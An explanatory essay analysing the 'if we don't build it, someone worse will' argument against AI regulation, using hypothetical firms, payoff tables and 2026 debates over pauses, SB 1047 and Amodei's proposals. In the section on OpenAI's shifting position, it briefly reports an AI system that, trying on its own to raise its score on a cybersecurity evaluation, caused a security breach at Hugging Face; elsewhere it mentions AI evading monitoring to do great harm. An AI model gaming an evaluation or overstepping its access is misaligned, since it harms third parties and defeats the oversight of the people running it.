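# The "If We Don't Build It, Someone Worse Will" Argument Against AI Regulation

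## The argument, premise by premise

"If we don't build it, someone worse will" is an argument against laws that would slow AI development. Some AI companies and their allies make it, usually while agreeing that AI is dangerous. They reason that someone will build powerful AI regardless, that a company taking the dangers seriously should get there first, and that a law holding such a company back therefore makes the world less safe. Unlike the usual complaint that regulation is expensive or clumsy, this objection rests on safety, which supporters of these laws also care about.

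Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, illustrate the argument. Alder tests its models for months and holds them back when the results worry its staff. Birch tests very little and is three months behind. A legislature proposes a law requiring every new model to pass a set of safety tests before release. Alder expects the tests to delay its own releases by four months and Birch's by none, because Birch can move its releases to a country outside the law's reach. If both guesses are right, Alder's next model will come out a month after Birch's instead of three months before it. Alder's chief executive tells the legislature that the law will put the more reckless company ahead, and asks the members to vote against it.

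Alder and Birch are both frontier developers, meaning companies that train some of the most capable AI models in existence. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer more precisely as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. On this argument, Alder is the careful developer, which takes safety more seriously than its competitors. Birch is the rival, meaning any developer, at home or abroad, that might take the lead if Alder slowed.

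A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next, here three months. People who want a lead for safety's sake intend to use that time to make AI safer. The essay *Have we already lost?*, looking back at the plans of people worried about AI in 2024, lists as a last resort winning the race by enough to have "many months of lead to burn". Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes a fuller version of the idea, which the essayist Scott Alexander wants to keep available under the name "plan C". Under this plan, the companies that worry about alignment (making an AI's goals match human values) get as far ahead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and work only on making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up. Buterin dislikes the plan, but his summary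 shows why a few months could matter so much to its supporters.

Written out in full, Alder's case has four premises and two conclusions.

1. P1, replaceability: if the careful developer slows, a rival will build comparable AI nearly as soon.
2. P2, the safety gap: the rival's AI would be more dangerous than the careful developer's.
3. Interim conclusion, from P1 and P2: the world is safer if the careful developer leads.
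4. P3, the uneven burden: the proposed rule would slow the careful developer more than its rivals.
5. P4, net harm: the danger added by losing the lead exceeds the danger the rule removes.
6. Final conclusion, from the interim conclusion, P3 and P4: the rule makes the world less safe.

### What would otherwise happen

The whole list depends on judging an act by comparing it with what would happen without it. On this view, someone who works on a dangerous technology may do good if another person would have done the same work worse. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company was founded in the hope of making the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

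The same comparison limits what Alder can blame on the law. Birch releases its model on the same day whether or not the law passes. The law changes only the order of release, so that Birch leads for one month instead of Alder leading for three. Any harm the law does has to come from that difference, so the step from P1 and P2 to the interim conclusion works only if the order of release matters.

There are several accounts of why it would. Under plan C, the lead allows time for safety work that nobody would otherwise do. More dramatically, the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this possibility as a key issue. Amodei argues that the leading company can pull the others upward "with more force", because competitors copy the practices that win it staff and customers. He adds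 that being ahead accelerates the field, and he denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. His reason for wanting to lead therefore differs somewhat from Alder's, and it would hold even if arriving first brought no special power.

### From leading to the law

The interim conclusion implies nothing about any law. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an example, an email that Sam Altman sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, before the two helped found OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". This combines P1, the interim conclusion and a mild form of P2. A few lines later, Altman promised that the new project would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". The two positions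 are consistent, because a person can want a particular company to be ahead and also want strict rules for all companies.

Getting from "Alder should lead" to "the testing law is harmful" requires facts about the law, and P3 supplies one of them. If the tests delay both companies by four months, both models come out later, but Alder keeps its three-month lead. If the tests delay Alder by two months and Birch not at all, Alder stays in front but has one month to spend on safety instead of three. Displacement, in which Birch takes the lead, happens only if the tests delay Alder by over three months more than they delay Birch. If Birch's models kept failing the tests while Alder's passed, the law would lengthen Alder's lead. P3 therefore depends on how much more the law burdens the careful developer than its rival, not just on the size of the careful developer's burden.

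Even a law that does displace Alder might be worth having. The tests may catch a dangerous fault in Alder's own model, since a careful company can still make mistakes, and they may give the public time to prepare. P4 is the claim that these benefits are smaller than the harm from losing the lead, and people who use the argument seldom state it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by the AI risk researcher Katja Grace, summarizes Scott Alexander's reasons against slowing AI. In her summary, a campaign by people worried about safety would disproportionately slow the United States, and criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so that "the reckless ones will get there first". The summary includes replaceability, the safety gap and the uneven burden, but it stops at the lost lead as if that settled the question, without estimating how much danger the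 slowing would have removed.

Grace suspects that omissions like this one come from a habit of treating any force greater than zero as unlimited. A rule that does not stop every dangerous project then looks worthless, and a pause that cannot last forever looks like no pause at all. Grace allows that this diagnosis may be unfair, but it does describe the mistake of leaving out P4, which compares two finite amounts and so cannot be assessed by naming only one. Four years later, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace denied P4 outright, calling the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little. Grace presents this as obvious and gives no figures, so the denial needs a calculation as much as the premise does.

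### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Alder's chief executive might say "we should not stop alone", "we should lead" or "we should not be regulated". These claims are easy to confuse in conversation, and someone who has established one can sound as if they had established all three.

"We should not stop alone" is about unilateral restraint, in which one developer slows or stops while the others remain free to continue. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that a company slowing down by itself would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the reasoning for a race as a small table of choices, in order to attack it. Each of two competitors does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The table is therefore a reason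 not to hold back alone, but not a reason against holding back together. Scott Alexander, for example, opposes the strategy known as SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") but still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a long criticism of him.

Unilateral restraint can also be temporary and conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that a company could stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. Showing that a permanent, unconditional stop would be futile does not show that this kind of pause would be.

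The interim conclusion, "We should lead," is compatible with slowing down a little, a treaty, and heavy regulation, as long as the careful developer stays ahead.

The claim "We should not be regulated" opposes binding rules, which legally apply to every developer within their scope, whether or not the developer would choose to follow them. *Triple Risk* reports that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, defend this claim by citing the risk of losing ground to competitors. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country will be more secure if it dominates AI by dismantling safety oversight.

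Stopping alone looks foolish because rivals can continue, but a binding rule takes away that freedom. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three companies racing through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies finish in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months under a common rule that fixes how much computing power each may put into research. When just one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. These numbers describe an illustrative scenario and are not a forecast. But slowing down alone and binding every company are different policies, and evidence that the first achieves little is not evidence against the second.

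Agreements fall between the two. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a company that pauses on its own has little to fear from antitrust law because it makes no agreement with anyone. Companies that agree with each other to pause may face more antitrust risk. Agreements can also be weak. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not address speed.

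Amodei more or less accepts the first two claims but rejects the third. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, he called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and said that his strategy works better from the front. The same essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators inside the companies, and would set speed limits on AI that improves itself. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Meanwhile, his company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, a small act of unilateral restraint. In *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, the writer Luise Freese (2026)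 calls the fear that somebody else will go ahead the textbook reason for having common rules.

### Who "someone worse" is

"Someone worse" can mean very different people. In Altman's email it meant Google. Nine months later Musk wrote to a colleague that a victory for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be "really bad news". More often now it means a foreign laboratory. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a fear among American companies and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead in AI. It can also mean the users of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried that people can customize such models until few guardrails remain.

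How well the premises hold depends on who the "someone worse" is. A domestic competitor may be only weeks behind, which makes replaceability plausible. But a national law binds that competitor as much as the careful developer, so the uneven burden needs further support, such as evidence that the competitor would cheat. A foreign laboratory is outside the law, which makes the uneven burden easy to believe, but replaceability depends on how far behind the laboratory is. The safety gap looks widest with open-weight models, because no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But most of those users cannot train a frontier model, so what they can do depends on how far the best downloadable model is behind the best closed one.

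This matters because the final conclusion follows only if the same rival satisfies every premise. If replaceability is true only of a close domestic competitor and the uneven burden only of an overseas laboratory, the argument can sound complete but applies to neither. Alder's case avoided the problem only because the example made Birch both close behind and able to escape the law.

### Where the positions part

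Most of the disagreement is over P1, P2 and P3. On replaceability, people disagree about whether a rival would arrive nearly as soon, whether it would also slow down, and whether it is further behind than it looks. On the safety gap, they disagree about whether any company is enough safer than its competitors to matter, and whether it would stay that way under the pressure of a race. Buterin sums up plan C, and a much more nationalistic American version of it, with the words "we are the good guys", which every competitor could believe about itself.

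Opponents of regulation disagree about who would bear more of the burden. According to VandeHei and Allen, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, rejected Amodei's proposals on the grounds that big laboratories could absorb the costs and startups could not. If he is right, the rule would hold back the small companies trailing Alder more than Alder itself, which is the reverse of P3.

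## The case that slowing a careful developer makes AI more dangerous

Alder's three-month lead is worth defending only if Alder can do something useful with it. The most common use is testing. If no competitor is close behind, a company can hold back a finished model for eight weeks while its staff look for faults, and lose little. If a competitor is one week behind, the same delay would put the company in second place for seven weeks.

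The blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, bases his case against a unilateral pause on this point. He expects any disaster to start with an AI that evades monitoring long enough to do great harm, for instance with biological weapons. Companies can make this less likely by spending more on monitoring during training or by delaying whenever something looks risky. Both are expensive, and Decker thinks companies will take such steps mostly out of conviction. Only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leading companies paused now, he argues, the trailing ones would catch up and the field would take bigger risks.

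Decker also believes that AI has no realistic way of killing everyone within the next three years, and his conclusion depends on this. A company should keep its lead while the danger is distant and use it to slow down when the danger arrives. Someone who thinks the danger is a year away could accept everything Decker says about leads and still want Alder to slow down today.

A lead may also give a company influence over how others behave. Amodei says that competitors copy the company in front. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls his company's strategy deeply flawed, but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. A company probably doesn't need much of a lead to have this influence, though. Competitors can copy a company that is level with them, and legislators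 will listen to any company that is big enough. A law that cut Alder's lead from three months to one would leave Alder with most of its influence.

People who fear losing control of AI value a lead mainly as time that can be used for safety later. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). A company that is far enough ahead slows down on its own and uses the extra time for safety, without falling behind. Carlsmith distinguishes this from "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down even though others will overtake. Burning a lead requires neither agreement from others nor a powerful body to enforce it, although the racing that produces the lead can also concentrate power. Carlsmith expects AI to greatly speed up alignment research, because human researchers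 are scarce and slow. If he is right, a month with a very capable system could be worth much more than a month today, which is a reason to save the lead until late in AI development.

Countries can also hold a lead, and some writers want them to bargain with it. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. Amodei once imagined a similar plan, in which a coalition of democracies gains an advantage, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and then offers AI's benefits to countries that support it. Amodei was not writing specifically about safety, but Carlsmith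 points out that such a coalition could enforce safety rules too. On this view, a law that gave up the lead early would also prevent the later agreement that the lead makes possible.

### The arithmetic of an unsafe leader

The argument works even if the careful developer is dangerous, as long as its rivals are more dangerous. Carlsmith shows this with an example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first and 60% if the other country does. If the other country is certain to race, you have a strong reason to race too, because coming first cuts the risk by ten percentage points, and if humanity survives you also get the world order you prefer. People who use the argument can therefore call their own work terribly dangerous without contradicting themselves.

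Carlsmith then supposes that the risk falls to 10% if neither country rushes. Rushing while the other country holds back would now add forty points of risk, so a country that expected the other to hold back would have good reason to do the same. This makes the example closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each player's best move is to cooperate as long as the other does, than to a prisoner's dilemma. Whether there is a race changes the risk by at least forty points, compared with ten points for who wins it. The case for leading therefore depends on assuming that the other side will race regardless. Carlsmith thinks this could be true of some competitors, especially those who do not believe that AI is dangerous.

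The size of the lead matters too, and it may be small. Carlsmith notes that if everyone races to gain a lead they can use up later, nobody may gain much of one. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month. Even a much weaker rival can catch up with a leader that stops completely. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months or so. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might be slower during a pause, because fewer people would be working on it, or faster if AI did the research.

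If Alder's lead is small, a testing law can more easily eliminate it, but less safety work is lost as a result.

### Plan C

Scott Alexander's Plan C, from the autumn of 2026, is a plan for using a lead, which he offers as a fallback to Plan A. Mowshowitz explains that Alexander uses "Plan A" for every plan that aims at a global pause and "Plan C" for everything else. Alexander restated his order of preference in a reply to Buterin, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause that the most "alignment-pilled" companies, meaning those most convinced that alignment is a serious problem, work out among themselves.

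That second choice is also the turning point of Plan C. In Vitalik Buterin's summary, the alignment-pilled companies race ahead, then stop together on the brink of dangerous superintelligence to make one AI safe before the others catch up. The joint stop looks like the most fragile step. Unless a single company is in front by then, companies that have competed for years would have to agree that the dangerous moment has come and trust each other to stop. Buterin suggested they might fail, and Alexander accepted that possibility. A careful company would then be racing against everyone, and Alexander defends even this. He argues that failing to strike a bargain after trying your hardest doesn't mean you should press the better side to surrender.

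Alexander offers four comparisons. He thinks both American political parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender. He would like every country to sign a disarmament treaty, but he would not want one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter, but he stays on it because he doesn't want to leave it to bad people. In each case the contest continues whether or not the better side quits, and quitting helps the worse side. These are P1 (replaceability) and P2 (the safety gap) in other settings, and Alexander asserts both openly. Pace answers on moral grounds, with comparisons in which the better side is building the same deadly thing as the worse one. Alexander's comparisons are also all about one side withdrawing alone. He would welcome a disarmament treaty,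 and nothing in his four cases counts against a rule that binds both sides.

Alexander also argues that helping one plan can hurt the other. In Mowshowitz's summary, Plan A benefits from public alarm, well-informed politicians and technology for checking that a pause is real, while Plan C benefits from persuading the companies. A campaign to get worried employees to quit might help Plan A but remove the people Plan C relies on from the leading companies. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so he expects many of the good outcomes to depend on Plan C.

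Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is 54%. If a campaign raises the chance of a pause to 12% but lowers the chance of survival under Plan C to 49%, the overall chance falls to 53.9%, even though the best outcome has become more likely. If the campaign lowered the chance of survival under Plan C by only half a percentage point, the overall chance would rise to 54.4%.

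The answer also depends on how hard alignment is. If the chance of survival under Plan C were only 10%, the same campaign would be worth running even if it cut that chance to 9%, because the overall chance of survival would rise from 18% to 18.7%. Alexander himself says his opponents' strategy can make sense for people who think alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C.

Mowshowitz rejects Alexander's conclusion but calls the point about Plan A's low odds Alexander's strongest. He agrees that extreme campaigns could damage Plan C, but expects reasonable ones to help even Plan C on balance. Neither he nor Alexander gives a measurement of the effect, and in the example above a difference of half a point was enough to change the answer.

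### From keeping the lead to opposing a law

Alexander defines the strategy he opposes as one in which worried companies must stop, worried employees should quit, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI by themselves, even if they expect China to continue. A national law of this kind binds companies in the country that passes it, but it is still unilateral restraint by that country, so the reasoning about Alder and Birch applies again with countries in place of companies. P3 is then easy to defend, since the rivals are abroad.

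This version of the argument applies to only some laws. A national ban would give up any lead, while a testing requirement that delays American companies by three weeks would leave most of a six-month lead intact. Alexander is also arguing against a duty to restrict AI whatever other countries do, which is much narrower than arguing against regulation. His emphasis has changed since Grace summarized his reasons against slowing AI in 2022, and he now gives priority to a pause that includes governments.

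Companies have used looser versions of this argument to oppose actual bills. In August 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have created safety protocols against critical harms, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and had state agencies enforce them. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener. Kwon supported the bill's goal of safe development but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, because national security is a federal matter and states competing with Washington for scarce experts would spread them too thinly. He argued that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China and advance democratic values, while SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

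Kwon asserted part of P3 when he said that the bill would slow companies in California, but he did not say that it would slow OpenAI more than its American competitors. He assumed P1, because America's lead is at risk only if someone else is close enough to take it. He left out P2. He wrote about democratic values and national security but never claimed that a rival's AI would be more dangerous than OpenAI's. He also left out P4, because he did not compare the danger of a smaller lead with the danger that the protocols might remove. As written, his argument is about national advantage, and it is about safety only if the reader adds P2.

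The letter's remedy is federal regulation, but if competition with China counts against SB 1047, it also counts against a federal law with the same text. OpenAI would have carried the same burden under that law, and Chinese companies would still have carried none. Kwon could reasonably answer that one law is cheaper to follow than fifty, but that is an objection to a patchwork of state laws. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported a similar reply from Wiener, who said that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". P3 and P4 are both claims about what a particular rule does, so they are hard to defend without discussing its provisions.

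Kwon also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California. Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's delegation raised similar objections. Incorporating elsewhere would be an example of leakage, the share of a restrained activity that moves to those the restraint does not reach. But a company can escape the law this way only if the law depends on where it is incorporated rather than where it does business. Withholding a model from California would be a loss for Californians, but the company would still have trained the model and would be as far ahead as before.

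The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had written to Wiener nineteen days earlier. In its opening paragraph, the firm predicted that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's position as the global leader in technology. It also said that the bill would not achieve its goals. That claim is half of P4, and it strengthens the argument. If a rule removes no danger, losing even a little of the lead is enough to make it harmful, and nobody has to estimate how dangerous the rival is. But the argument still needs P2, because a shorter American lead makes the world less safe only if the country behind would build more dangerous AI, and the letter's opening paragraph is about leadership in technology.

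OpenAI's position has shifted since then. In July 2026 an AI system trying by itself to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and later added, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". That month Anthropic endorsed a petition signed by many AI company employees, and its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls for tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development. Fortune noted that the petition did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told the magazine that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted the option of one later. Some laboratory leaders have since gone further and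 asked for binding rules. All this is compatible with the argument for leading, since a company can want a way to slow every developer and still refuse to slow down first.

### Rules that do harm whoever is in front

Some reasons to think regulation could increase the danger do not depend on any company being careful, or on its believing that it is. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 post, presents four of them as short stories.

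In one story, Alice works on a company's safety team and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has found. The regulator, however, is withholding approval because the model has become slightly worse at recognizing faces, especially those with tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice's manager agrees that this hardly matters, but he tells her to fix it or lose her job because the law requires approval. The rule does harm even without a rival or a race, by using up the time of the people who might have found the real problem. The story bears on P4 because people weighing a rule's costs against its benefits tend to assume that the rule removes at least some danger, and here it adds some. The writer thinks this would be common, and compares it to the review boards that approve research on human subjects.

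Two of the other stories are about rules that favor the powerful. In one, a small group cannot get permission to use computing power for a harmless experiment on how AI models work inside, while defense contractors and the biggest laboratories get permission easily because the forms suit them. In the other, a licensing law for large models ends useful open-source AI. Everyone has to buy from a few giant companies, which eventually make more than half of all goods manufactured in the United States. As a real parallel, the writer cites an American environmental law that, as enforced, has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but few similar ones for renewable energy.

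These two stories do not fit well with Alder's case. They describe rules that slow small companies and leave the leaders alone, while P3 says that the rule holds back the company in front. If Alder is the leader, such a law would lengthen its lead. An opponent of the law can fear either effect, but cannot easily claim both about the same law and the same company. (A separate charge, that AI companies warn of danger in order to obtain such laws, is one that Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects as clearly false.)

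The remaining story contains all four premises of the argument. A hit film about an AI-made virus frightens the American public, and the government shuts down every major AI laboratory. Research moves abroad, much of it to India and China. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as it was before the shutdown, but now in countries that care less about safety. The safety research that Americans did in the meantime, on weak systems, turns out to be nearly useless. The story therefore includes P4, because the delay achieved nothing. However, the law in the story is close to a total ban, which seems much more likely to drive research abroad than four months of testing would.

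The stories illustrate ways regulation could go wrong, but they aren't evidence of how often it does. The writer acknowledges that they are archetypes and that some exclude each other. The writer doesn't expect all of them to happen, but does expect more than one if heavy regulation passes.

Carlsmith supports restraint but lists ways it can backfire. He wants the law to forbid AI companies that might kill everyone from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear safety standards. That law would bind his own employer, so his list is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

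Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. Countries that wanted to restrain AI everywhere might merge their efforts into a single project, or rely on one country with overwhelming military superiority to enforce the rules. He thinks this concern applies much less to most domestic regulation, because a regulator can approve or stop a project without building any AI itself. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies planes without making them. The concern is therefore strongest against a world authority and quite weak against a testing law like the one facing Alder.

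He also fears that badly designed restraint will cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Another concern is an "overhang", in which progress builds up during a pause and then reaches a society that has had no chance to adapt to it. Waiting also exposes humanity for longer to dangers unrelated to AI. Carlsmith appears to put these at about 0.1% a year, rounding up from an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. If so, a year's delay that cut the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point would remove about ten times as much risk as it added from these other dangers, but a delay that achieved nothing would leave humanity slightly worse off.

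The item on Carlsmith's list closest to "someone worse will" is losing ground to authoritarian countries. He says this could happen if democracies regulate at home in ways that authoritarian governments do not, or if an international agreement gives those governments time to catch up. It could also happen if inspectors had to see a company's secrets to judge its safety, and the secrets then leaked. In principle an agreement could keep every country's relative position the same, but he expects that under real ones the leading democracies will often lose some or all of their lead. He thinks people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this. His version of the safety gap differs from Alder's because he fears permanent rule by an authoritarian winner, which could happen even if its AI were perfectly under control.

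## The case that the same premises call for rules binding every developer

Carlsmith works for one of the companies in the race, and he wants a law that could stop it. Several laboratory leaders now hold some version of this position, and the first two premises of Alder's argument support it. According to replaceability (P1), Alder achieves little by slowing down, because Birch carries on. According to the safety gap (P2), Birch's AI is more dangerous than Alder's. If both are true, the useful step would be to slow Birch, which a legislature can do but Alder cannot do by slowing itself.

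The safety gap also makes a common rule more valuable. Suppose one in twenty of Alder's models has a dangerous fault, and one in four of Birch's. If both companies release the same number of models, a compulsory test that finds half of all faults will stop five times as many dangerous models at Birch as at Alder. So if Alder's chief executive calls Birch reckless, that is also a reason to test Birch's models.

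### A rule that both companies would vote for

A small table shows how a company can race and still want a rule against racing. Each company's score is its share of a market worth 10 points, minus a deduction for danger. The companies get 5 points each if they move at the same pace, but if only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. The deduction applies to both companies because a disaster would also harm the one that didn't cause it. It is 1 if both hold back and 6 if both race. Each company believes it is safer than its competitor, so it puts the danger at 4 if it races alone and 7 if its competitor does. The numbers are invented, and only the order of the resulting scores affects who races.

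| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | Alder 4, Birch 4 | Alder −6, Birch 5 |
| **Alder races** | Alder 5, Birch −6 | Alder −1, Birch −1 |

If Birch races, Alder scores −1 by racing and −6 by holding back. If Birch holds back, Alder scores 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. Alder therefore races in either case. Birch reasons the same way, so both race and score −1. A law that makes both companies hold back would give each of them 4, so both would vote for it. A law that holds back only Alder would give it −6, which is why the uneven burden (P3) matters so much to Alder's chief executive.

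Both companies prefer the common rule because they think racing is very dangerous. If Alder expected to win nine tenths of the market in an open race and put the danger at 6, it would score 3 and still prefer the rule. If it put the danger at only 2, it would score 7 and oppose the rule. A company that calls the danger grave and still opposes every common rule needs some other reason, such as a belief that its competitors would cheat.

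The rule also has to give safety researchers time they can use. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, presents the best arguments for racing, then disputes them. One is that alignment research may advance mainly by studying more capable models, so slowing AI would slow the safety work too. Amodei thinks this was roughly true in 2023, when a public letter called for a pause. He compares aligning the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

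### Hockey helmets

The economist Thomas Schelling described the same pattern among ice hockey players in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). The paper opens with a 1969 Newsweek report, published after Ted Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a serious head injury. Many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared ridicule. One player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made them wear helmets, they would all do it and nobody would mind.

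On his own, the player could decide only whether to wear a helmet himself, and he thought wearing one would put him at a disadvantage against bareheaded opponents. A league rule would change what everyone wore, so nobody would lose ground and everyone would be safer. He could consistently vote for the rule and play without a helmet until it took effect. For the same reason, an AI company can consistently refuse to stop alone while supporting a rule that requires every company to stop.

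Racing while waiting for a law can be a consistent position and still be a bad one. A hockey player without a helmet mostly endangers himself, but an AI company that races also endangers people who never chose to take part. The case for a rule is therefore stronger in AI than in hockey, and the excuse for racing until it arrives is weaker.

The position is insincere if the company would reject the rule once a legislature offered it. Nobody can observe this directly, but there are signs. One is asking for rules that only newcomers would struggle to meet, which is what Sacks suspects when he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The National Hockey League's helmet rule of 1979 was similar in that it exempted players already under contract, so a veteran could support the rule without having to wear a helmet. Another sign is supporting regulation only where no bill is pending, for example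 by telling a state that the matter is federal and then telling Congress that it is international. In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked for federal rules instead, so the test is whether it supports a federal bill with real obligations. A third sign is refusing measures that would barely reduce the company's lead, such as letting inspectors in.

The leading company has a particular reason to favor a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. A rule that keeps companies in their current order is easy for the leader to support. Its support is better evidence of sincerity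 when the rule would let others catch up, or would cost the leader money whatever its competitors did. The leader's self-interest doesn't make the rule a bad one, just as the players' motives had no effect on how well helmets worked.

### What AI companies asked for in 2026

In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics was moving far too slowly for AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

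The employees' petition that Anthropic endorsed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out in July and now has 1,386 signatures. It describes almost exactly the situation in the payoff table, with every company and country under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories ask the American government not for a law but for support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, adds that this works only if it is done internationally, and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

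On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps need not come strictly in that order.

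Anthropic committed itself to admitting evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of the other frontier companies. This was the only part of his outline that he explicitly wanted governments to impose on competitors. The second step depended on companies coordinating with each other, and he wanted government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei sought an American antitrust waiver and that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. A waiver would allow companies to agree on a slower pace but would not oblige any of them to do so.

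The White House accord of 29 September made nothing compulsory. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the companies committed themselves to four layers of controls and audits, and left open the possibility that Congress would later write the framework into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still help a later law, because companies that already had internal controls and auditors would spend less to comply.

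By 30 November Amodei wanted much more in law. He outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen report that the proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to develop the next one. They quote his reason for wanting legislation, which is also the hockey player's: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Only Anthropic's own early adoption of parts of the framework remains voluntary. Amodei presents it as a demonstration and hopes to formalize it over time.

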